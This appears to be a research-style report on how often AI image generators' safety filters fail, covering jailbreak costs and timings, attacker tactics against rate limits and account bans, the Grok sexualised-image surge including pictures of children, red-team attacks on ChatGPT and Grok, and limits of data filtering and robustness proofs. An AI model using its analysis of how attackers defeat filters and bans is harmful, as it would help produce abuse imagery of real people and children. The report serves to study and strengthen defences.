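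No image service gives answers like that, because a refusal rules out only one prompt instead of half a billion. A yes-or-no answer carries one full bit of information only if both answers are equally likely. If one prompt in a billion works, a refusal carries about 1.4 billionths of a bit.

Chance makes the feedback even less informative. Suppose an attacker tries two prompts 100 times each, one that works once in 1,000 tries on average and one that works once in 10,000. About 90% of the time, neither will succeed at all, so the attacker won't know which is better.

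An attacker can still learn from refusals, because similar prompts tend to get similar results, so a prompt that nearly works may be close to one that does. A nine-digit combination lock has a billion combinations, but if it clicked at each correct digit, anyone could open it in at most 90 tries. Real attackers get more feedback than a silent lock would give and less than a clicking one would, but we can't calculate how much.

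### Copying a prompt that works

An attacker who finds a working prompt can share it with others, who then don't have to search for one. If 10,000 people each try a prompt twice, and it gets past the filter half the time, the result is about 10,000 failures, 100 times as many as in each burst in the earlier calculation. At a rate of one in a billion, OpenAI's service would have 208 failures a year, so this one prompt would produce about 48 years' worth.

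Copied prompts often work less reliably than the first success suggests. If an attacker tries 1,000 different prompts once each, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, at least one will probably succeed, but that prompt will still fail 999 times in 1,000 for everyone else. *The Great Pretender* (2026) measures reliability by how often an attack works on all of k tries, a rate that falls as k grows. But someone who wants one picture needs a prompt to work only once, and a prompt that fails half the time has a 99.9% chance of working at least once in ten tries.

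Companies consider how easily an attack can be shared when they judge how serious it is. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. The scale is for cyberattacks, but most of it would also apply to image generation. A jailbreak is rated more severe if it works on many tasks, is easy to reproduce or is easy to find. One that is already public gets the highest score for being easy to find.

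### How long does it take an expert?

The best evidence on how much effort real attacks take comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body whose experts try to defeat the safeguards of leading language models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says AISI found a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of harmful requests, for every system it had tested. The jailbroken models gave forbidden information about as accurately as similar models without safeguards.

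An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that unlocked one system's answers about biological misuse. Getting such answers from a system released six months later took an expert more than 7 hours and a new jailbreak. AISI attributed the increase to extra layers of safeguards, including better training and monitoring, and to faster repair of discovered jailbreaks. It expected a novice to need far longer than an expert.

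Progress was uneven. In a December 2025 talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, the AISI researcher Davies (2025) put the time needed to find a jailbreak at about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break. In data from a public competition, a model's score on a standard test of ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to attack. The amount of work the company had put into its defences mattered most. By February 2026, AISI had an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems.

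If a jailbreak takes seven hours of expert work, that is a serious obstacle for one person who wants one answer, but a much smaller one for a group that can share it. At $100 an hour, the jailbreak costs about $700, or 70 cents each if 1,000 people use it.

The nonprofit FAR.AI measured the cost of attacks in dollars. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), researchers ran the same automated attacks on four language models in July 2026. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or cyberattacks.

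| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all fields together, $24 for cyberattacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, probably over $14,000 |

These costs assume an attacker who does little beyond running the tools. For some of the models, an attacker with the expertise to learn from what worked could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks, which roughly shows how much feedback helps in practice. FAR.AI also warned that the result for the two strongest models does not prove they are safe, since it covers only the attacks in the test.

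All of these figures are for text, and an image service could be harder or easier to attack. It could be harder because a filter can check the finished picture for nudity, regardless of the prompt. But an attacker who wants one fake nude of one person needs only a single success, which should usually take less work than finding a universal jailbreak.

There is also no standard way to compare these numbers. According to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, developers and governments have no agreed method for judging whether safeguards work, even for biological misuse, where companies have invested most.

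### Why fixed tests overstate safety

Most published safety scores come from a fixed set of prompts. This makes it easy to compare two versions of a model, but if a developer keeps using the same set, the model will improve faster on those prompts than on others. Suppose a model fails on 50 of 1,000 test prompts, and the developer fixes those 50 and their close variants. The score rises from 95% to 100%, but an attacker who uses other prompts may notice no difference.

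In an adaptive test, the attacker can change the attack in response to the defence. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) notes that researchers have repeatedly adapted their attacks to break defences that had looked robust against a fixed set. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports the same for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Several defences that stopped most attacks in fixed tests let through up to half of the adaptive ones. That paper proposes a new defence, so its authors had some reason to make the older ones look weak, but the finding fits AISI's experience.

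*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of research on attacks and defences, lists assumptions that the field relies on without checking. Two of them are that testing against a fixed set of attacks measures safety and that average robustness is close to the worst case. The second is doubtful because, by the formula for the failure rate, the average can stay the same while the worst prompt fails anywhere from once in a billion tries to every time.

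Fixed tests are still useful for showing that old weaknesses haven't returned. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its language model GPT-6 Astra describes retesting the model on jailbreaks from earlier rounds and running new automated attacks. On a set of jailbreak tests for cyberattacks, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, so the share that got through fell almost fivefold, to 8.5%. But an attacker with 50 such prompts would still expect about four to work, and could discard the rest.

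Adaptive tests are also limited to the weaknesses that particular testers can find with a particular budget, and an attacker with more time may find others. Testers also have to choose between making many attempts and making fewer, better ones. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts of rare failures to make this choice, and when the choice affected the result, they picked the better option 79% of the time.

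### Can a service make attackers give up?

Attempts take time and money, so most people will stop before they succeed. How much this helps depends on how patient they are. The table shows the chance that a person gets at least one forbidden picture.

| Tries before giving up | Prompt fails 1 in 1,000 | Prompt fails 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 63% |

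Safeguards that are ten times better prevent nine in ten successes by people who give up after ten tries, but only 37% of successes by people who will try 10,000 times. Most of those persistent users' other successes are only delayed. Limiting how many pictures an account can make each day has a similar effect. At 100 a day, a prompt that gets past the filter 1 time in 1,000 takes ten days on average to succeed. That will discourage someone acting on impulse, but not someone willing to run a script for a month.

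Banning accounts can do more, because it ends the search. Suppose each attempt has a chance s of success and a chance b of getting the account banned. The chance of success before the ban is then s/(s + b). If s is 1 in 1,000 and b is 1 in 20, this is about 2%. Someone who can open new accounts freely would need about 51 on average, so the ban's value depends on how hard it is to open them. Most people will run out quickly if each account requires a verified identity, but the ban is mainly a delay if all they need is a new email address.

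The same ban does very little against someone with a copied prompt that works half the time. That person has a 91% chance of succeeding before being banned.

A company also can't ban people after one flag, because most flags are wrong when harm is rare. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, nearly 10% of innocent users who make 100 pictures would be wrongly flagged at least once. Only about 1 in 6,500 would be flagged three or more times if the flags were unrelated, though they wouldn't be for a medical illustrator, whose pictures all look alarming in the same way. Waiting for a third flag therefore protects nearly all innocent users, but it also gives an attacker more chances. If the filters catch 90% of forbidden pictures and the model draws whatever it is asked to, an attacker has a 27% chance of getting a forbidden picture before the third flag, compared with 10% before the first.

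One compromise is to treat suspicious accounts more strictly. OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it considers high risk, and an image service could do the same with its filters. The strictest setting in the earlier example, with 99.999% recall, would block about 1.8 billion harmless pictures a week if it applied to everyone, but fewer than 200,000 if it applied only to accounts that together make 1 in 10,000 pictures. This helps against people who keep searching for a prompt that works, but not against a newcomer with a copied prompt, who hasn't done anything suspicious yet. Anthropic instead widened what it calls the safety margin for all users of Claude Fable 5, so that a cyber request has to look clearly safe to get through. That covers newcomers too, but it blocks more harmless work.

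When a defence makes people give up on one service, some will try another. FAR.AI expects attackers to try several models until they find a weak one, and they have good reason to, since the price of an attack ranges from $24 to over $14,000. The well-defended service has fewer failures, but the total number of harmful pictures may hardly change.

### Giving less away

A service can also explain less when it refuses. If it gives the same short message for every blocked request, the attacker learns little except that the attempt failed. This could considerably reduce the number of filter failures if attackers relied on hints in the refusals to find a working prompt before they gave up.

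Vague refusals can't hide which prompts work, because the attacker receives the picture when one succeeds. They also don't hinder people who copy a working prompt. They do make the service worse for innocent users, who can't tell whether to change a word or abandon the idea. Someone whose harmless film poster keeps getting blocked may reword the request ten times, which looks much like an attacker's behavior.

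### Patching what people find

According to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn about it. But they often don't learn about it, because researchers have no safe and reliable way to report what they find. Anthropic has since set up a reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. The problem is worse for image generators, because people who get past the filter usually want their prompt to keep working.

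How much a patch helps depends on its speed. If people use a half-failing prompt 1,000 times a day, it produces 500 failures a day. A patch after one day prevents 3,000 of the 3,500 failures that would have happened in a week. Over a year,

failures = number of discoveries × average number of failures before each patch

Twenty discoveries a year, each causing 500 failures, would produce 10,000 failures. A one-in-a-billion rate allows only 208, so each discovery could cause only about ten before the company noticed and fixed it, even if no failures happened by accident.

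Patching lowers the long-run number of failures if it makes working prompts scarcer, which will happen if each fix covers a whole family of prompts and the service otherwise stays the same. The rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours in AISI's tests suggests that repeated fixes, together with new layers, make jailbreaks harder to find. But new model versions and new subjects keep adding prompts that nobody has tested, and an attacker may get around a narrow fix by slightly changing the wording. Some weaknesses could also take a long time to fix. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that exploits a fundamental ability of the model. And a company can't patch copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

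Delaying an attacker is useful in itself for some harms. AISI argues that strong safeguards can create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders prepare before a dangerous ability becomes widely available. Governments can use that time to stockpile medicines, and software companies can use it to fix vulnerable programs. The argument is much weaker for abuse pictures or fake nudes, because the victim can't do much to prepare and a picture obtained a month later does nearly the same harm.

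Developers also can't patch a prompt until it has caused a failure, unless a tester finds it before an attacker does. For a service that averages one failure in a billion, a few failures before each patch may be tolerable. If no failures are allowed, testers must find every working prompt before attackers do.

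## What have deployed image generators shown?

The best public measurement of harmful pictures from a large image service is of Grok, because its account on the social network X posted pictures where anyone could count them. ChatGPT delivers pictures privately, so outsiders know about its failures mostly from researchers who got past the filters and told a journalist.

### Counting Grok's pictures

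In late December 2025, X began letting users edit any picture on the site with Grok in one click. Many users asked it to undress women in photographs the women had posted themselves. Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million pictures between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) in the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*.

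The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimates that Grok made about 3 million sexualised pictures for X between 29 December and 8 January, or 190 a minute. Researchers drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million pictures Grok made for X in that period. An AI tool classified 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised, and the researchers applied that share to the full 4.6 million.

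The definition covered any photorealistic picture of a person in a sexual position or situation, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes, or with sexual fluids, so an ordinary beach photograph could count. The researchers didn't have the prompts or the original pictures, so they couldn't tell how many of the people shown had consented or how many of the originals were already sexualised.

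With 20,000 pictures, sampling error would typically change the 65% by less than one percentage point, and the total by about 30,000 pictures. The AI tool's mistakes could change the total by ten times as much. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 95%. If all its mistakes were false alarms, the true total would be about 2.7 million, and if they were all misses, it would be about 3.3 million.

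The estimate for children depends on far fewer pictures. The sample contained 101 sexualised pictures of people who appeared to be children, which scales up to about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a 95% range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Researchers checked these pictures by hand and counted only people who were clearly under 18, so they probably left out some older teenagers. But swimwear was enough for a picture to count as sexualised, so some of the 23,000 may not meet the legal definition of CSAM.

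Two other teams made their own counts. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find pictures of women and another to decide whether those pictures were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) used Google's Gemini to label pictures from the days around the start of the surge.

| Source | Dates | Pictures analysed | What it counted | Share |
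|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 Dec to 8 Jan | 20,000 | Sexualised pictures of anyone | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 Jan | 525,000 | Sexualised pictures of women | At least 41% |
| Bouchaud | 25 Dec to 1 Jan | 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% |

The results differ less than they seem to. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the pictures of people in minimal attire showed women, so pictures of women in minimal attire made up about 43% of the total. Conger and colleagues found nearly the same share, 41%, with a similar definition and a much larger sample.

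A fourth count is harder to reconcile with the others. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, found about 6,700 sexualised pictures an hour on 5 and 6 January, according to The Star's *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). That is fewer than the roughly 11,400 an hour implied by the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate, yet Oh put the sexualised share of Grok's pictures at 85%, the highest of the four. She may have seen only some of the pictures, or counted different things. Her hourly figure was still about 85 times the average of 79 she found on other leading websites for such pictures.

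The counts differ most for children. Bouchaud checked the pictures of people Gemini judged to be 18 or younger and found 30 of girls or young women in minimal attire, or 0.15% of the sample. At that rate, 4.6 million pictures would include about 7,000, not 23,000. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but differences in dates and definitions can explain it. Most of Bouchaud's sample dates from before the surge, and Bouchaud warned against generalising beyond the data.

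### X's response

On 28 December, Grok produced a sexualised picture of two girls who looked between 12 and 16. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) pointed out that a user had prompted Grok to write the "apology" that soon appeared on its account, and that xAI itself had stayed silent for days. On 3 January, Musk put the responsibility on users, writing that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. His statement did not change what Grok would generate.

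X then limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users, on 8 January according to Conger and colleagues and on 9 January according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate. AI Forensics reported in *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) that verified users had made only 22% of the images before the change. A paywall reduces the number of images but not the chance that a paying user's request succeeds.

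The first announced change to what Grok would draw came on 14 January, when X said it had taken technical measures to stop Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. It said the measures also applied to paying users (Bloomberg, *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People*, 2026). AI Forensics found that the share of pictures showing people in minimal attire fell from about half in late December to under 10% on 13 and 14 January, so some safeguards may have been in place before the announcement.

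The measures had gaps. Grok's account afterwards ignored most requests to show people in bikinis but still put people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, according to Conger and colleagues. The restrictions also didn't cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual pictures in private.

### What Grok's numbers measure

These figures are little help in estimating how often a strict filter fails, because Grok didn't have one. AI Forensics stressed that users didn't need to bypass any safeguard, since simple, direct requests worked. In August 2025, xAI had introduced a "Spicy Mode" on Grok's website for adult content, including full nudity. The 65% therefore mostly measures what the company allowed and what people asked for during a craze.

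Many of the 3 million pictures may not be failures in the strict sense of breaking a stated rule. X said in January that it had zero tolerance for "non-consensual nudity", but it isn't clear that a picture of someone in a bikini broke any rule before the 14th. The pictures of children are a better test because Grok's acceptable use policy already prohibited sexualising children, as Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) noted. If all 101 such pictures in the sample broke that rule, the failure rate was about 1 in 200, or 5 million times one in a billion.

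That rate applies only to Grok's public account on X. Grok's developers claimed 5.5 billion pictures in 30 days that January, which would be about 2 billion in 11 days. The 4.6 million pictures on X would then be about 0.2% of the total, and nobody outside the company could sample the rest. But even if every other picture was harmless, 23,000 failures in 2 billion is 1 in 86,000, more than 11,000 times the one-in-a-billion rate. So for a permissive service, a sample from a small part of its traffic is enough to show that it falls far short of the target.

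Checking a random sample of 20,000 pictures couldn't show that a strict service meets a one-in-a-billion failure rate. By the rule of three, finding no failures in that sample only shows that the rate is below about 1 in 6,700. At OpenAI's volume, a service with that result could still produce 600,000 failures a week.

The episode shows how much a company's choices matter. The share of pictures with people in minimal attire fell at least fivefold in about two weeks, without any new filtering technology. The counts don't separate changes in the safeguards from changes in the requests, so part of the fall may have come from users losing interest or access.

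### Attacks on stricter services

In June 2026, the BBC reported that researchers at Mindgard, a British AI security company, had got ChatGPT to produce sexual and graphically violent images. The researchers said people could also use the weakness to make sexual deepfakes of real people, according to The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026), which summarised the BBC's report. OpenAI replied that it had investigated "this trend" and added safeguards against that type of prompt. The researchers said they could still get disturbing images afterwards, according to TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026).

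This shows that at least one prompt had an elicitation probability above zero, which OpenAI didn't dispute, but not how high that probability was. The picture in a news report could have taken two tries or two thousand. It also doesn't show the average failure rate over ordinary traffic, because the same story could have come from a service that fails once in a billion pictures or once in a million. OpenAI's word "trend" suggests that ordinary users were already sharing similar prompts, so there could have been many failures, but OpenAI gave no count.

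Mindgard has a commercial interest in showing that AI systems are insecure, which is a reason to treat its predictions carefully. Its founder told Axios that with more time on the same attack, "you will find worse stuff". That may be true, but it is a guess, because nobody had made those pictures.

He was talking about Grok. In July, Mindgard reported that the attack on ChatGPT also worked on Grok, whose developer was by then called SpaceXAI. When journalists tried the prompt, Grok refused every time, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images*. Mindgard said repeated attempts could eventually succeed, and gave Axios a video of the attack working the previous weekend.

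Both reports can be true. If the prompt worked once in 20 tries on average, ten tries in a row would all fail about 60% of the time, while someone who tried 100 times would almost certainly succeed at least once. Ten refusals would only rule out, with 95% confidence, a success rate above about 26% per try. The company may also have fixed the weakness between the two tests, or Grok may have treated the two user accounts differently. Both sides could have helped settle this by publishing how many attempts they made.

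It is again unclear whether the Grok pictures count as failures. SpaceXAI warns in its terms of service that some requests may lead to "sexual situations, or violence". A nude picture of an invented adult might be allowed on Grok but clearly violate ChatGPT's rules, so the two services could produce the same picture and have different failure rates.

One attack worked on two companies' products, which suggests that separate developers had left the same gap, much as Knight and Leveson's students made mistakes on the same inputs. If that is common, an attacker who finds a working prompt for one service can more easily attack the next, and a company that buys a second filter from a competitor may gain less protection than it expects.

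Attacks on the leading services can still succeed fairly often. A September 2026 study achieved a human-verified success rate of up to 13%, while the success rates of earlier methods fell to nearly zero.

News reports cover successful attacks and leave out most failed ones. If a security company spent a month attacking an image service and found nothing, few journalists would write about it. The number of stories about a service therefore depends on how many people are testing it and how famous it is, and a service with no stories may just have had less attention.

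### Counts of abuse pictures found online

Investigators can look for harmful pictures that have already spread instead of testing a service. In the first half of 2026, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that monitors child sexual abuse material worldwide, assessed 6,310 AI-generated pictures that met the legal definition of such material (bdnews24, *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed...*, 2026). It found 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, 2026). The monthly average therefore rose to about 2.8 times the 2025 level.

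The Internet Watch Foundation's *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (March 2026) gave an older total of 8,029 for 2025, but that total includes videos, so it isn't comparable with the figure of 6,310.

The rise could be due to people making more of this material, analysts getting better at finding it, or both. The Internet Watch Foundation explained in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* that its count of AI videos depends partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports. The same is presumably true of its count of pictures.

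The Grok episode shows how much the IWF's count can leave out. The estimate of 23,000 sexualised pictures of children in 11 days is nearly four times the IWF's total for six months. The main reason may be that the IWF counts only illegal pictures, while the Grok estimate includes children in swimwear. But the IWF also can't assess every picture on a site where half a million appear in a day.

Readers can learn even less from these totals about which tools made the pictures, because it usually isn't possible to tell from a picture of abuse which model produced it. It may come from a commercial service whose filters failed, from an app built to undress people, or from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computer without a service's filters. The IWF thinks the spread of open video models may have contributed to the rise in abuse videos in 2025. If people make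 most of the material with open models, the count could double even while every commercial service became safer.

If OpenAI's image service failed once per billion pictures, it would have about 104 failures in six months at its present volume. If all of those were abuse pictures, the IWF's 6,310 could include all or none of them, because people who obtain such a picture in a private chat may never put it online.

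Reports from victims have similar limits. Report Remove, a British service that helps children get sexual pictures of themselves taken down, received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Those numbers include pictures altered with ordinary editing software and exclude children who don't know that a fake exists or are too ashamed to report it. The reports are good evidence that the harm is real and growing, but they can't be turned into a failure rate for any image generator.

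### Does any company publish the rate?

OpenAI's published tests for Images 2.0 and 2.5 use provocative prompts, so they don't measure the failure rate in ordinary use. Google and xAI don't seem to have published such a rate either.

OpenAI probably has much of the data it would need to estimate its filters' failure rate. In April 2026 it said it had expanded its "online and offline monitoring", but it didn't publish the results. To estimate the rate, it would need a judge with known recall to check a random sample of delivered pictures, including those that no filter flagged.

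Even a modest sample would put a limit on failures in real use. If a company checked a million randomly chosen pictures with a perfect judge and found no failures, it would have shown a failure rate below three in a million. At 4 billion pictures a week, that still allows up to 12,000 failures a week, so the check would not establish a one-in-a-billion rate.

Companies have reasons not to publish such a number. By publishing any figure above zero for CSAM, a company would admit that its service had made illegal pictures, which could have legal consequences, and it would look worse than a rival that published nothing. Measuring the rate also means checking a sample of private pictures that nobody has reported. Facebook has nevertheless published the prevalence of hate speech for years, and an image service could start with less sensitive categories such as gore. To be useful, the rate would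 need to come with the number of harmful requests, because a craze like the one on X can raise the rate even if nobody changes the filters.

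## Could cleaner training data or a mathematical proof give a guarantee?

Testers have to count or estimate a filter's failures because some forbidden pictures always reach it. They wouldn't need to if the generator couldn't make such pictures, or if someone proved that the filter would block them all. Researchers have tried both approaches, and others have tried to prove that filters can't work.

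### Training only on harmless pictures

An image generator learns from captioned pictures, usually collected from the web, and some of them show violence, nudity or hate. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) tested how much it helps to remove the unsafe ones before training. They trained the same model several times on collections that differed only in size and share of unsafe pictures. The main collection held 7.94 million pictures, all made by other AI generators, and an automatic judge flagged 96,000 of them (1.2%) as unsafe.

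Each trained model then made 10,000 pictures, 9,000 of them from prompts meant to draw out unsafe content and 1,000 from harmless prompts.

| Unsafe share of the training pictures | Unsafe share of the pictures the model made |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

The share of unsafe training pictures mattered more than their number. With the same 96,000 unsafe pictures, 20.6% of results were unsafe when the collection held nearly 8 million pictures, and 26.2% when it held 1 million. Removing the unsafe pictures had no measurable effect on picture quality, so developers have little reason to keep them. But the benefit was modest, since if a service's failures fell in the same proportion as when the unsafe share went from 1.2% to zero, 208 failures a year would become about 170.

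The remaining 16.6% may have come from unsafe training pictures that the judge missed. Friedrich and colleagues therefore built a stricter collection, in which four judges had to accept every picture. This removed another 14.7% of the pictures, but 13.6% of the results from the model trained on the rest were still unsafe. The artificial training pictures weren't the cause either, since the unsafe share rose to 23.1% when the researchers used 1.5 million real pictures from the web that had passed the original judge.

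They ruled out other causes and inferred that the model probably combines harmless things it has learned into unsafe pictures. Some of the 16.6% may be false alarms, since the four judges' figures for the same model ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%. The text encoder, which turns a prompt into numbers for the generator, also contributed to the problem. An encoder trained to avoid unsafe meanings reduced the unsafe share from 16.6% to 9.6%.

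On harmless prompts, the judge flagged about 1% of the pictures regardless of the training data, and the researchers attributed these flags to errors by the judge. A thousand harmless prompts per model are far too few to show how often such a model fails in ordinary use.

After training a model, developers usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small set of attractive pictures. Friedrich and colleagues did this with pictures that all four judges considered safe, and every model became less safe. For the model with the cleanest training data, the share of unsafe pictures rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. They suggest that fine-tuning makes a model better at drawing everything, including unsafe things. So developers can't assume that a model is as safe after fine-tuning as it was before, even if every new training picture is harmless.

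### Combining two permitted concepts

A model trained on pictures of cats and pictures of top hats can draw a cat in a top hat, even if no training picture showed the two together. This ability to combine concepts makes image generators useful, but it also means that a developer can't stop a model from producing a forbidden combination just by removing pictures of it from the training data. A model that has learned 10,000 concepts can form about 50 million pairs, far too many for anyone to check.

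US law defines CSAM by two elements, a person under 18 and sexually explicit conduct. A model that has learned each separately may be able to combine them without having seen an abuse image. Child safety organisations therefore recommend removing images of children from training data that also includes adult sexual content, and OpenAI, Google and Meta are among the companies that have pledged to follow their recommendations. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works.

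They first compared more than 20 automatic methods for finding children in captioned pictures. The best one found 93.9% of the pictures with children but wrongly flagged 35.0% of those without. In a training set of 2 billion pictures, of which 7% show children, this method would miss about 8.5 million pictures of children.

For legal and ethical reasons, Creţu and colleagues used pictures of a child wearing glasses as a harmless substitute for abuse pictures. They trained models on filtered and unfiltered versions of two datasets and asked people to judge the results. The filter made the models less likely to draw a child wearing glasses, but 7 to 12 tries, depending on the dataset and the prompts, still gave a 95% chance of at least one such image. That implies a success rate of about 22% to 39% per try.

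The researchers suggest measuring security by how long an attack takes. Suppose a developer wants an attacker to need 20 years for a 95% chance of success, and each try takes ten seconds. That allows 63 million tries, so each try can have at most about a 1 in 21 million chance of success. The filtered models missed that standard by a factor of several million. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that abuse pictures are more complex than pictures of glasses, so the real numbers could be quite different.

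Filtering still had some effect. Children in the filtered models' images looked at least six years older than those in the unfiltered models' images. Each extra attempt an attacker needs also gives the service's other filters another chance to catch a picture or flag the account. The study tested training-data filtering alone, so it doesn't show how much that filtering would add to a full set of safeguards.

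The researchers also tested what perfect filtering would achieve, using an existing image model and a cartoon creature that first appeared after the model was trained. About 100 tries with descriptions of the creature produced no picture of it. By the rule of three, this shows only that such prompts succeed less than about 3% of the time, but it suggests that perfect filtering can work against people who can only type prompts. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on pictures of the creature, 87 of 100 results showed it wearing glasses.

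A developer could go further and remove all people from the training data. Nichol and colleagues did this earlier and couldn't get their model to draw anyone. Such a model would be much less useful than current image generators. Removing just the children also had side effects. The filtered models drew older-looking mothers, and one had more trouble drawing playgrounds.

### What a robustness certificate promises

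A test covers only the inputs that somebody tries, whereas a mathematical proof can cover an unlimited number at once. A robustness certificate is a proof of this kind for a classifier, such as an image filter. It guarantees that the filter's verdict F stays the same for every picture x′ within a distance ε of a given picture x:

F(x′) = F(x) whenever ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε

To calculate the distance, researchers usually square the change in every colour value, add up the squares and take the square root.

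*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) explains that one way to get a certificate is to build a filter whose score can't change quickly. Suppose the filter calls a picture harmful if its score is above zero, and the score can change by at most K for each unit of distance between two pictures. If a picture x has the score f(x), every picture closer to it than |f(x)|/K gets the same verdict. For a score of 2 and a K of 4, the certificate covers a distance of 0.5.

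That is a very small distance. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, each with three colour values between 0 and 1, turning a single pixel from black to white moves the picture by about 1.7, so a certificate for a distance of 1 doesn't cover even that. If the change is spread evenly over the whole picture, the certificate allows each value to change by about 0.26% of the full scale, which nobody would notice. Certificates like this protect against tiny changes calculated to fool a classifier, but they don't cover a new picture of the same subject, which is what an attacker gets by rewording a prompt.

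Another method, which *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (the 2019 paper) applied to standard sets of photographs, adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes the most common verdict. For a filter with two possible verdicts, the certified distance is

σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the strength of the noise, p is the share of noisy copies that get the winning verdict, and Φ⁻¹ turns that share into a number of standard deviations. The tester has to estimate p from a sample, so this certificate depends on statistics after all. If σ is 0.5 and all of 1,000 copies get the same verdict, the certified distance is about 1.4 with 95% confidence. With 3 billion copies it would be about 3.0, only slightly more than twice as far.

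Many pictures don't get a certificate. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) reports that, in a test of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, the original noise method gave a correct and certified answer for 49% of pictures at a distance of 0.5 and 37% at a distance of 1. Newer methods do better, and a filter that only has to separate harmful from harmless pictures has an easier task. But it would still have to certify nearly every picture to come close to a guarantee.

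A certificate guarantees only that a filter's verdict won't change, not that it is correct, as Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) emphasise in *Position*. A filter that labels every picture harmless never changes its verdict, so every picture would qualify for a certificate. If a better filter mislabels an abuse picture as harmless, that mistake can be certified too. Cullen and colleagues add that ordinary certificates are unlikely to cover a picture that someone has rotated or shifted.

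Certificates for prompts have similar limits. The guarantee in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) can cover a harmful prompt with extra text at the end, up to a fixed length, but not the same request in different words. For image classifiers, *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) describes extending its certificates to changes of meaning as an open problem.

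### A proof needs a definition of harm

To prove that a service never delivers a harmful picture, someone would first have to define "harmful" precisely enough for mathematics. Nobody has done this, and it may not be possible. In Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser similarly said she didn't know what it meant for AI systems to follow human values, because those values seem to keep changing. In the study by Creţu and colleagues, people didn't always agree even on whether a picture showed a child wearing glasses.

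Proving that a service never delivers a harmful picture would be easy, but of little use, if the company defined a harmful picture as one that its filter flags. The proof would work because the service withholds every flagged picture. It wouldn't cover the forbidden pictures that the filter doesn't recognise, which are the failures that matter.

Even a perfect definition wouldn't be enough for a guarantee at present. Creţu and colleagues point out that researchers don't understand image generators well enough to prove what these models can't produce.

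### Can anyone prove that filters must fail?

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proved that there are language models that no fast prompt filter can protect. An attacker can write harmful prompts for these models that the filter can't tell apart from innocent ones. The proof relies on cryptographic puzzles that take a minimum amount of computing to solve, which the model has enough time to do but the filter doesn't.

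The result depends on three main assumptions:

- The filter runs much faster than the model.
- The puzzles really do take that long to solve, which cryptographers assume but haven't proved.
- The model reacts to the hidden requests. Ball and colleagues designed a model for the proof that does this, and they acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived.

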